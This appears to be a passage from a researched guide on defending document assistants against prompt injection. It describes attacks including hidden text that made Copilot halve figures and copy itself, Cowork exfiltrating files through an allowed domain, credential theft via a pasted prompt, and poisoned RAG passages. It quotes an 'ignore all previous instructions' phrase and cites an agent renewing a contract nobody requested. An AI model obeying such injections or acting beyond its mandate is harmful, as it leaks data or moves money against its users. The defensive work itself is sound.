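Chen and colleagues also gave each model the same page twice, once to classify and once while doing a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it. This is a good reason to check for injections in a separate step instead of expecting the assistant to notice them while it works, and a reason not to treat a good detection score as evidence that the assistant will resist an attack.

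A **deny-list** blocks text that matches known phrases or patterns, such as "ignore all previous instructions". It is fast and predictable, but it misses anything its author didn't think of, including paraphrases and other languages. In about a quarter of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the injection was in a different language from the page. In the Copilot for Word case, rewording the attack defeated the fixes. A deny-list can also block harmless text, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack.

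Combining defences helps against known attacks. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined a pattern list and classifier with marking text by source and checking the model's output. This lowered the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single defence lowered it to about 39%. The combined system wrongly blocked 4.8% of harmless inputs. They used older models and a fixed set of samples, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

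Ahmed and colleagues' pattern list and classifier screen what the user types. In the invoice example, such a filter would check the clerk's question but not the supplier's PDF. A document assistant needs the filter to check text extracted from files, including files the assistant fetches itself. Even then, the filter will miss the altered totals and reordered clauses described earlier, because they contain no instructions.

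### Adaptive attacks on 2026 models

By autumn 2026, fixed attacks had become a poor test of the best models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a large public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Newer studies have therefore used language models to revise the attacks.

Chen and colleagues started with injections found on real websites and allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. After each failure, one model diagnosed the cause and another rewrote the injection.

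| Target model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, attacks that change something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

Trajectory Labs also tested Sonnet 5, and no attack succeeded against it with the reviewer on. The two tests differ in several ways, and most of the successful attacks here involved false or manipulated answers, which Trajectory Labs wasn't measuring. Still, attackers changed a file, message or other record in about 8% of the relevant tasks, even though Sonnet 5 is one of the most robust models available. For the invoice assistant, this suggests that attackers could cause a misleading summary considerably more easily than a change of bank details, though neither is rare enough to ignore.

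The most recent study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), used 16 attacking agents that worked in teams and shared notes on what they had tried. Together they had 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they tried to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user asked for a tutoring session and the agents' goal was to make the model record a set of blood pressure readings.

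Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted all of the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 320 in only 10 scenarios, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did so in just one.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in at least 96% of scenarios through 150 attempts when weaker models ran the attack, but in only 87% when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. A vendor's test result can therefore go out of date when attackers get access to a better model, even if the vendor's model hasn't changed.

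These rates may be higher than most operators would see, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and chose harmless goals, so that a model couldn't resist an attack merely by refusing to do something dangerous. Under those conditions, attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in nearly all of the main scenarios. In a smaller experiment with Google's defences on, mostly harmful goals and fewer attempts (25), a version of the attack succeeded against the same model in 6 of 80 scenarios.

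The attacking agents also got detailed feedback after every attempt. An attacker who emails a malicious invoice to a company usually gets none, and has to practise on another system and hope the attack also works on the company's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points to evidence that attacks often transfer poorly between open models and the leading commercial ones. But an attacker can pay to use the same commercial model as the operator, and can practise on the assistant itself if it is open to customers.

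### The rate to plan for

No published test measures how often a malicious invoice would succeed against a particular company's assistant, so any planning figure requires judgement. For a robust current model with the vendor's safeguards switched on, 4% per malicious file is a reasonable figure for attacks that nobody has tuned against that setup. This is a cautious reading of the Trajectory Labs result and allows some margin for the difference between coding work and document work.

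Even with the best models, an operator should plan for an attacker who can practise to succeed about one time in three. That is close to the overall results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 4 Argon under adaptive attack. The estimate may be too pessimistic where the safeguards are good and the harmful action is obvious, but there isn't yet enough independent evidence to justify a much lower one. With an open-weight model, or one whose vendor publishes no results under adaptive attack, the operator should assume that a determined attacker will succeed.

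Small success rates add up over many files. If a company receives 20 malicious invoices in a year and each has a 4% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 56%. At 0.4% each, it is still about 8%. A company might accept either risk if the worst outcome is a poor summary that a clerk will check, but it shouldn't if a single success can send a supplier's payments to a thief.

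## Which uploads should be accepted, and how should the others be handled?

A few per cent of malicious files work, so fewer attacks succeed if fewer of these files reach the assistant. Security advice therefore often includes limiting uploads from unknown sources. An operator has to decide what counts as a file's source before it can turn that advice into a rule.

### Why a trusted uploader is not enough

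OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet*, a checklist from a security non-profit, tells developers to accept files only from authorised users. This helps when attackers have to upload the file themselves, but not when an authorised clerk uploads a supplier's invoice that contains an attack.

Some files reach the model without anyone attaching them. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported an attack that Håkon Måløy demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word. While drafting a quarterly report, Copilot searched OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, and picked a malicious market analysis from outside the folder that held the other sources. Hidden instructions in that file made Copilot halve every financial figure and copy the instructions into the finished report in white, eight-point text. When Måløy then attached only that report to a request for the next quarter's draft, Copilot halved the new figures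 and copied the instructions again.

By that stage the malicious text was in an ordinary internal document, so a rule based on who created the file would have let it through. In *AI Worming through Word*, Willison (2026) called this the first hidden-text attack he had seen that deliberately copies itself. Each step still requires someone to use Copilot with the infected file, and Måløy didn't report any real attacks.

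If an assistant can read a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can in effect upload content to the assistant by sending an email. According to *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide by the security company Wiz, a flaw called EchoLeak let a single crafted email make Copilot leak private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft patched it in May 2025.

Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search an index of passages from many documents and add the most relevant ones to the prompt. An attacker can write a malicious document to match a particular question, so the assistant may retrieve it even from a large index. Schneider's *RAG security* cites research from the 2025 USENIX Security conference in which five such documents in a database of millions were enough to manipulate the answer over 90% of the time.

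A document that an employee started can also contain text from outsiders. Tiptap's *Security recommendations*, written for developers who add AI features to its text editor, warn that the tools for reading documents and discussion threads can return text from untrusted people.

When a file enters any place the assistant can search, the operator should determine who could have written or changed its text. By the time a clerk types a question, nobody may remember where the file came from.

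### Four classes of origin

No standard defines classes of origin for document assistants, but four are enough for most operators.

| Class | Who could have written or changed the content | Example | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | Only the operator's staff and systems | The expenses policy, kept where outsiders can't edit it | Accept |
| Expected | An outsider, using a channel meant for that kind of file | A known supplier's invoice, or a CV sent through a job application form | Accept with reduced capabilities |
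| Unexplained | Someone the operator can't identify, or an outsider sending something nobody expected | An invoice from a company that isn't on the supplier list | Hold for inspection |
| Barred | Anyone the operator has decided not to take files from through that channel | An anonymous upload to a tool meant for staff | Refuse |

"Reduced capabilities" means the assistant loses its more powerful tools while it works with the file. David C passes on a simple form of the rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier can't edit the company's records, so an assistant reading the supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to either.

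An upload from a supplier of ten years gets the same treatment as one from an unknown job applicant, because someone could have broken into the supplier's mailbox. The long relationship still helps when something looks odd, because the clerk can call a phone number already on file.

Staff who inspect a file can reclassify it from "unexplained" to "expected", but they shouldn't reclassify it as "internal". They can confirm, for example, that a new supplier exists and that someone ordered the goods, but the text still came from outside and they may have missed something in it.

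The internal class is usually smaller than it looks, because staff routinely save outsiders' PDFs on shared drives. A folder counts as internal only if outsiders' files never go into it. Holding every old file with no record of origin for inspection would stop work. It is more practical to limit the assistant's search to named folders and treat every unlabelled file in them as expected.

### The intake controls, in order

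A file's class determines how it is first handled, and later checks can only make that handling stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, publishes guidelines for gateways, the systems that control traffic between networks. It says gateways should block files that they identify as malicious or can't inspect, and quarantine suspicious files until someone has reviewed them.

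That guidance and OWASP's are about ordinary malware, not text aimed at a language model, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each control works.

| Control | Ordinary malware | Injected instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Authentication and rate limits | Deter some attackers | Slow down an attacker who practises on the assistant |
| 2. Limits on file type and size | Stop some | Stop very few |
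| 3. Malware scanning | Stops malware the scanner recognises | No effect |
| 4. Removal of active content | Stops macros and scripts | Little or no effect |
| 5. Conversion to a simpler format | Stops much of it | Can remove hidden text, but not visible text |
| 6. Separate storage | Limits the damage | Keeps unchecked files away from the assistant |
| 7. Origin label | No effect | Doesn't stop them, but lets software restrict the assistant |

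**Authentication and rate limits.** OWASP recommends identifying uploaders so that the application can set limits for each of them. Limits also make it harder for an attacker to refine an attack on a language model through repeated attempts. A limit of ten files a day would spread the 320 attempts in Google DeepMind's study over about a month, though an attacker could get round it by using several accounts or practising elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends checking any digital signature on a file. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but a dishonest supplier can sign an invoice containing a hidden request.

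**File type.** OWASP recommends accepting only the few file types the business needs, such as PDF and DOCX for CVs, and warns against trying to list the dangerous ones instead. The sender controls both the file's name and the type declared during upload, so software should also check the file's opening bytes, though attackers can fake those too. GCSB's *Content Filtering*, part of the New Zealand government's security manual, explains that allowing fewer types leaves fewer vulnerabilities to exploit.

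Archives such as ZIP files need particular care because they can contain files of any other type. OWASP advises against accepting them. An operator that must accept them should unpack them, check every file inside and apply the size limit to the unpacked contents, since a tiny archive can expand enough to fill a server's storage.

These limits leave the operator with fewer text extractors to test, and a page limit can keep documents below the length at which a service stops reading pages as images. The limits do little against injected instructions, which fit easily in a short PDF.

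**Malware scanning.** The Australian Signals Directorate recommends scanning with several different antivirus engines. OWASP suggests antivirus or a sandbox (an isolated environment for opening files safely), and warns that public scanning services can leak the files sent to them. The text extractor should also run in a sandbox, because a malicious file can exploit a flaw in the software that parses it. None of these measures affects the hidden request in the supplier's invoice, because antivirus software looks for malicious code and the request is just a sentence about bank details.

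**Active content** is anything in a document that can run, such as a macro in a spreadsheet or JavaScript in a PDF. Sanitising software removes it and keeps the rest of the document as intact as possible. helium.sh's *file upload*, a checklist much like OWASP's, calls this type of product "Content Disarm & Reconstruct". An operator shouldn't assume that such a product removes hidden text, since it is also designed to preserve the document's contents.

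**Conversion** needs the most thought, because a method that works against malware may not stop prompt injection and can even make it worse. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples include turning presentations into images and PDFs into plain text. Images leave out hidden text, but plain text can keep it while removing the signs that it was hidden. The operator should scan the original, convert it, preferably to images, and keep the original for any later investigation.

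OWASP recommends keeping uploads on a different server from the application. For a document assistant, the main requirement is that its search tool can't reach a file until the checks are finished. In the invoice example, the mail system saved the PDF straight into a folder the assistant could search, when it should have saved the file to a holding area first.

OWASP also advises replacing the sender's file name with one generated by the application, for reasons to do with file systems. In a document assistant, this also removes any instruction a stranger may have put in the file name, which would otherwise enter the prompt when a search tool lists files by name.

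### An origin label that follows the text

The intake software should attach a label to every file it accepts. A good starting point is the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) guidance on data transfers, which recommends logging who authorised each transfer, what it contained, where it came from or went, and when, why and how it happened. The label should also record the file's class, the channel it arrived through, an identifier for the original, and the name of anyone who released it from a hold.

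According to 0x4d31, a security site, software that loads documents into an index typically attaches a file name, author, date and access level, but deployments rarely verify where each passage came from. The author field in a PDF can't replace a label because the sender can put any name there. Only the intake software should set the label's class, and the model should not be able to change it.

RAND's *Data Provenance* notes that tracking of origins typically begins when an organisation first collects the data. It also has to continue afterwards, and two rules cover most cases:

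- When software splits a file into passages for an index, every passage keeps the file's label.
- When the assistant writes a document, the document gets the least trusted class of anything in the prompt, including files that the assistant read but didn't cite.

Nakrani argues in an online book that an index "inherits the trust of its worst member". That is right if nobody has labelled the passages, but if each one is labelled, the operator needs to restrict the assistant only when it retrieves a passage from outside.

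In Måløy's demonstration, these rules would have marked the first quarterly report as "expected" because Copilot had read an outside market analysis while writing it. The figures would still have been halved, but the next person to use the report would have seen from the label that it contained outside material, and an investigator could have used the label to trace the report back to the original file.

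The main drawback is that labels spread. A single outside passage changes the class of a report and of every document based on it, so after a year very little may still count as internal. Short, structured values can be cleared by a check, and one that GCSB lists is whether the data in each field falls within the permitted range. If ordinary code has confirmed that an invoice total is a number of a plausible size, that field can't contain an instruction, although the number may be wrong. No equally safe check exists for a page of prose.

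An operator using a commercial assistant may be unable to attach labels or act on them. The operator can instead keep outside files, and anything generated from them, in separate folders that the assistant can't search during sensitive tasks. Måløy recommends checking Copilot's documents before reusing or sharing them, but says customers can't fully solve the problem.

### Real and false alarms

Suppose a company receives 10,000 uploads a month, of which five are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In an average month, it correctly flags 4.5 files and wrongly flags about 100, so only about one flagged file in 23 is malicious.

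The proportion of alarms that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of uploads that are malicious, *s* is the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* is the share of harmless files that it flags. When *p* is tiny (here 0.0005), this proportion depends far more on *f* than on *s*. Even a scanner that caught every malicious file would produce about 100 false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless files, it would produce about ten false alarms, and nearly a third of all alarms would be real.

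The scanner is still worth having. Checking 104 files at five minutes each takes less than nine hours a month. Without the scanner, 60 malicious files a year would reach the assistant, and at the 4% success rate suggested earlier, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 91%. With it, about six would get through, and the chance would fall to about 22%. But the company shouldn't let the scanner refuse files automatically, because it would turn away about 100 honest senders for every four or five attackers.

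Real detectors can do much worse than this hypothetical one. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 real CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text meant to influence screening.

| Detector | Malicious CVs caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
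| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |

The figures imply that DataSentinel flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 CVs. The other two detectors missed nearly all the hidden text because they look for instructions, and over 90% of that text was keywords, such as skills the applicant might not have.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for concealment instead. One applies simple rules about font size, colour and visibility, then uses a language model to check only the excerpts those rules flag. It took 1.35 seconds per CV, and 86% of its alarms were real. The other uses a vision model to compare the page images with the extracted text. It took about 25 seconds per CV, and 93% of its alarms were real.

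The researchers checked 100 of the CVs that both the rules and the vision model had flagged, and all 100 were malicious. Among CVs that only one detector had flagged, the share was 60% for the rules and 48% for the vision model. An operator with two different scanners could therefore start by inspecting the files that both flag.

It is less clear how many malicious CVs both detectors missed. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that neither had flagged and found no malicious ones. By the same arithmetic as before, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 CVs, more than twice as many as the detectors found.

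### When receiving strangers' files is the job

An accounts department can hold an unexpected invoice for a day without much trouble, but recruiters, insurers and courts can't avoid files from strangers.

The best evidence comes from recruitment. Zhang and colleagues ran their rule-based detector on 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that contributed to the study and now uses both of the study's detectors. It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. The rate is closer to 0.9% after allowing for false alarms, but could be higher if the detector missed cases. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Applicants were evidently hiding keywords to fool older screening software before language models became common in recruitment.

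At these rates, a recruiter with 10,000 applicants should expect about 100 flagged CVs, about 14 of them false alarms. The false alarms in the study included decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments left by conversion tools, and unusual headers and footers. An applicant who used a fancy template might not know the text was there, so automatic rejection would be unfair as well as wasteful.

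The better approach is to screen every applicant on what a person can see. If the assistant reads images of the pages, hidden keywords give no advantage and an applicant with a fancy template is not penalized. A recruiter can review the flagged excerpts and decide whether any amount to cheating.

*ResumeShield* (2026) strips out concealed content, normalises the text's encoding, neutralises instructions and marks what remains as data, without retraining the model. It was tested only on synthetic CVs, and an attack counted as successful only if it changed the outcome of the screening. A recruiter could apply the same test by having the assistant score each flagged CV twice, once in its original form and once from the page images, then reviewing those with large differences first.

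Nobody appears to have published comparable counts for insurance claims or court filings, so the advice for these rests on reasoning. An insurer can't refuse a repair estimate just because it has never dealt with the garage. The insurer can treat a claim form and its attachments as expected files, and hold only those that fail a check.

Cleaning or converting a court filing changes it, and the exact file may be evidence. The court should store the original untouched and give the assistant a converted copy, labeled to link it to the original. The court may also need a file that a scanner correctly flags as malicious. In a fraud case, for example, an exhibit could be the email that carried the malicious instructions. The court should record each filing's arrival time before any checks begin, so that a hold doesn't make the filing late.

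If an operator refuses a file, it should tell the sender and offer another way to supply the information, such as a web form with separate fields for dates and amounts. The operator shouldn't say which check the file failed, since an attacker could use that to revise the file.

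## What should the assistant be able to do after reading an untrusted file?

An invoice from a known supplier passes intake only if the assistant processes it with reduced capabilities. These limits are useless if the model can remove them. David C advises designers to put more effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that limits what the system can do, regardless of what text the model produces. If a session can't change bank details, a hidden request to change them fails even if the model tries to follow it.

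Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise that shows why these limits have to be enforced outside the model. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A network rule blocking the outside address, or a file rule blocking access to the credentials, would have stopped the leak every time.

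### Dropping privileges in practice

One rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose content it reads. This is a form of least privilege, the older principle of giving a component only the access its current task needs. Taken literally, the rule would stop an assistant from searching the company's files while it reads a supplier's invoice. That is a little too strict, because the assistant has to look up the purchase order to check the invoice. It can safely keep some read access if nothing it reads can leak.

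*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design that implements the rule in software. It splits an agent into two parts and gives each its own access token, a credential that determines which tools and data the holder can use. The trusted part handles the user's request and results from trusted tools, and its token gives it the user's access to private data. The untrusted part handles everything else. It starts with an empty prompt each time, sees only what the system explicitly passes to it, and has a token for a minimal set of tools. A hidden instruction can make the untrusted part request a change to bank details, but its token doesn't allow that change.

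Some current products give add-ons more access than they need. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) found that add-ons in one family of agents get the agent's full access as soon as they load, so an add-on that needs only one configuration file can read every file the agent can.

Overly broad permissions can also cause problems without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. A permission for "payment of this approved invoice" is therefore better than one for "payments under £500".

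OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that each cover one task, with limits placed as close as possible to the effect they control. In the invoice example, the supplier database itself should reject a bank-details change from an invoice-checking task, so that the company doesn't depend on the assistant's software to withhold the tool. The company should also recheck permissions after updates, because a connector that can only read today may gain write access, and it should keep new abilities off until somebody has reviewed them.

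### The three conditions for exfiltration

Exfiltration, which means sending private data somewhere an attacker can read it, requires three things at once. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, and the external channel carries the private data out. The invoice assistant has all three, since it can search company files, read suppliers' PDFs and send email.

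Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and broadens two of the three conditions. The second also covers access to sensitive systems, and the third also covers changing state, such as updating a record. This suits the invoice assistant better, because a thief can change a supplier's bank details without any data leaving the company. Under Meta's rule, an agent should meet at most two of the three conditions within a session. If it needs all three, it should run only with supervision, such as human approval.

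Each property can be removed, at very different costs:

| Property removed | How | What the accounts department loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted content | Let the assistant read only files written by staff | The assistant can't check suppliers' invoices |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Give the assistant the invoice and nothing else | It can check the arithmetic, but can't compare the invoice with a purchase order |
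| Outbound channels and changes | Turn off email and record updates | The clerk has to do these in a separate session |

The last option clearly gives up the least here. It doesn't have to apply to the whole session, because Meta accepts that an agent can safely switch from one pair of properties to another if the switch breaks the chain of attack. The assistant can start a session with access to email, then lose it for the rest of the session when it opens the first outside file.

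An assistant can still leak data when its email tool is turned off. Willison points out that a tool can pass on stolen data by making a web request, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. For example, if the assistant's answer includes an image whose address ends in a supplier's account number, the clerk's browser sends that number to the image's host as soon as it displays the answer. The assistant's answers should therefore appear as plain text, without remote images or clickable links.

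Restricting an assistant to well-known websites helps less than it seems to, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a more precise check, in which ChatGPT automatically opens only the exact addresses that an independent web crawler has already found in public. For any other address, it tries a different site or shows a warning. The crawler is unlikely to have found an address that an attacker built to contain a user's private data. This check is a sensible compromise for a research assistant, but an invoice assistant has no reason to open web pages, so its operator can block them.

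### Claude Cowork and the permitted domain

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (an isolated simulated computer) that can reach only a short list of internet domains. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview, the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions in a document could still make Cowork send a user's confidential files to an attacker.

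Cowork sent the files out through Anthropic's own domain, which was on the list of allowed domains because Cowork can't work without it. The hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork used it to upload the files there. According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, no step needed a person's approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in another test.

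Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product to Anthropic before Cowork existed. Anthropic later confirmed that it should not have closed his report, according to a note dated 30 October 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that, after PromptArmor's disclosure, Anthropic promised to update the virtual machine.

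Anthropic described the fix in a post on containment, which Willison (2026) recommended at the end of May 2026. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes requests to Anthropic's domain only if they carry the session's own token, so a key planted in a file no longer works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) repeated that account in July without citing an outside test. Based on Anthropic's account, the reported route appears to be closed.

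Anthropic now describes an entry on a list of permitted domains as a "capability grant", since it gives access to every function available at that domain. The same problem can arise with any permitted service where a stranger can open an account, including cloud storage and online forms. An operator that permits such a service should have its software check which account receives the data, as well as the domain. Anthropic also observes that the virtual machine remained secure, but a proxy that Anthropic had built for the purpose failed. This gives operators good reason to prefer well-established security software to their own and, if they can, to give the session that reads files no network access.

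### Fixed plans and fixed fields

Turning tools off is awkward when a task needs both reading and acting, as when the clerk wants the assistant to check the week's invoices and email the results to the finance manager. Several designs handle this by separating the two jobs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, all based on the principle that once the model has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of model, but think that agents built for a narrower job can.

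In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its planned tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and software permits only those calls. If a user asks the assistant to check invoices, the list would be to search, read and report, so a hidden request in an invoice to change bank details would have no effect.

An injection can still change the contents of a permitted call. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient but can rewrite the message. Tools that look harmless individually can also do damage in combination. An assistant limited to finding and moving files could be made to find sensitive ones and move them to a public drive.

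A stricter method is to let only a few fixed fields pass from the file to the part of the system that acts. For an invoice, it could work like this:

1. The company's software starts a new instance of the model for each invoice, with no tools and no other files in its prompt.
2. The instance fills in a form with the invoice number, date, currency, total and purchase order number. Software can force the output into this format.
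3. Ordinary code checks each value. The date must be a real date, the total must fall within a plausible range, and the purchase order must exist.
4. The code discards everything else and passes the checked values to the main assistant.

If a separate model instance reads each file, a malicious invoice can affect only its own result. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant collects a month's invoices, and each instance may return only whether its file is an invoice. The worst an attacker can do is get a file wrongly counted as an invoice, and they could get a file counted anyway by sending a real one.

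A free-text field weakens the design because text in a "comments" box can carry an instruction to the next model. Where a field has to contain words, the form should offer a list of options. For instance, the reader could choose a supplier from the company's records instead of copying the name from the page. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed fields for the same reason, but says that fixed fields and isolation don't remove the risk completely.

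The drawback is that any information without a field is lost, such as a note that half the order will arrive late. With a yes-or-no field for "contains a message to the customer", the clerk would at least know to look at the page.

Anthropic warns companies against trusting a reader's output more than the file itself just because their own system produced the output. The fields in that output should keep the file's origin label.

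### A reader without tools

Fixed fields don't suit a request for a written summary. The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, lets text pass through the system without reaching the model that controls the tools. A quarantined model with no tools reads the file. The privileged model, which can call tools, receives the user's request but never the file.

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to email the finance manager a summary of a supplier's letter. The quarantined model writes the summary, and ordinary software called an orchestrator stores it under a name such as SUMMARY. The privileged model can then produce a call to email SUMMARY to the manager, and the orchestrator inserts the text only when the call runs. Instructions in the letter can corrupt the summary but can't reach the model that chose the recipient.

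The weakness is in the inserted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and can also see private notes. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in the reply, which the system then sends as planned, so the attacker doesn't need to control a tool. An operator using this pattern should therefore give the quarantined model only the file it has to read.

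### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system published by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich in 2025, adds a check on where each value came from. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to update a supplier's bank details from a letter that the supplier sent:

1. The privileged model writes a short program based only on the clerk's request. The program finds the letter, extracts the account number and updates the record.
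2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it opens the letter, it tags the contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the account number, and the interpreter gives the number the same tag. Neither model can change it.
4. Before updating the record, the interpreter checks the operator's policy for that tool. If the policy says that account numbers must come from a verified source, it blocks the update.

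Without the last step, the program would follow the clerk's request and put the thief's account number in the record. The request was genuine and the plan was correct, so checking only the plan would have found nothing wrong.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses a tagged design of this kind mathematically. In its email example, the policy blocks every send call, whatever the quarantined model does. This result is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on which attacks were tried. But the result covers only the system and policy in the example, and a policy that blocks every send also blocks legitimate replies. Operators have to write policies that allow ordinary work, and a badly written policy can also allow an attack.

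*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, describes a related system called Fides, which labels values by both how far they can be trusted and who may see them. Fides plans one step at a time and keeps the results in variables, while CaMeL writes its whole plan at the start.

Neither approach suits a task whose steps are written in the untrusted file, such as "do whatever this supplier's registration letter asks". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data. Passing a little information back to the planner can help, but *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that it is hard to pass enough through a restricted channel. The system often becomes less useful, or developers have to build a separate workflow for each kind of task.

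The loss should be small for invoice checking, which follows the same steps every week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also expect little loss for most uses of an email and calendar assistant, because the choice of actions rarely depends on what a message says. The loss would be much greater for an assistant that staff use for any task that arises.

A simpler safeguard is a software gate that checks proposed actions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested one for agents that run commands on a computer. The agent submits each action in a structured form, the gate applies its rules, and an approval works only once and only for the exact command the gate examined. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when actions ran directly and 7.7% of the time with the gate. The gate also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

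One refusal in nine would irritate most accounts departments, and 7.7% is too high for bank details. Both figures would probably be lower for the invoice assistant, because it has only four tools, whereas a computer command can do almost anything. But the result shows that a limit enforced by ordinary software can still fail if the software has to judge a wide range of actions. A rule that turns a tool off entirely is much easier to get right.

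### Permissions for the invoice assistant

The invoice assistant can combine these measures. The company's software keeps a record for each session of what has entered the prompt, and consults it before every tool call. There are three states, and a session can move only to the right in this table:

| Ability | No outside content yet | Checked fields from an outside file | Free text from an outside file |
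| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search and read files | Folders the clerk may use | Invoices and purchase orders only | Invoices and purchase orders only |
| Change bank details | Only to a number the clerk has typed, with human approval | Off | Off |
| Send email | To staff, or to suppliers with human approval | To staff only, using a template filled with checked fields | Off |
| Open web pages, load images or show live links | Off | Off | Off |
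| Save notes for later sessions | On | Checked fields only | Off |

The search tool must also update the record, because its results may include file names or extracts written by outsiders. After the assistant reads its first outside file, it can no longer email suppliers, even at addresses the company has used for years, because an attacker may be reading the supplier's mailbox.

To get the other abilities back, the clerk starts a new session with an empty prompt. She shouldn't paste text from the invoice into it, because the assistant would treat that text as her own request. She also shouldn't copy the new account number from the invoice, because the software can detect that she typed it but not where she got it. She should confirm the account number by calling the phone number already on file.

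These permissions stop the attack that began with the hidden request in the supplier's PDF. The model may still propose changing the bank details, but the supplier database will reject the change. A hidden request to email out the supplier list also fails, because the email tool is either off or accepts only the template.

A false amount in a permitted field can still get through. Suppose the purchase order is for £1,400, the printed invoice is for £4,100, and hidden text makes the reader return 1,400. The value is plausible and matches the purchase order, so the assistant lists the invoice as correct. The clerk then pays the £4,100 printed on the page.

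The company can prevent this by having its payment software use the checked figure. The supplier would then receive the agreed £1,400. If the hidden text raised the figure in the field instead, the comparison with the purchase order would catch it. But an electricity bill has no purchase order, and a false total within the usual range would pass every check in the table. For bills like that, the clerk needs to compare the extracted total with the page, and with the meter reading or contract if the amount matters.

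## Which tool calls should be reviewed, and what must the reviewer see?

The invoice assistant's permissions leave two kinds of tool call for a person to accept or reject before they run: changes to a supplier's bank details and emails to a supplier. Human approval helps only if the person can see enough to tell a good call from a bad one, and if the software then runs exactly what they approved.

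### How the pause works

Most developers get the pause from a software library. In the one described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the process then works like this:

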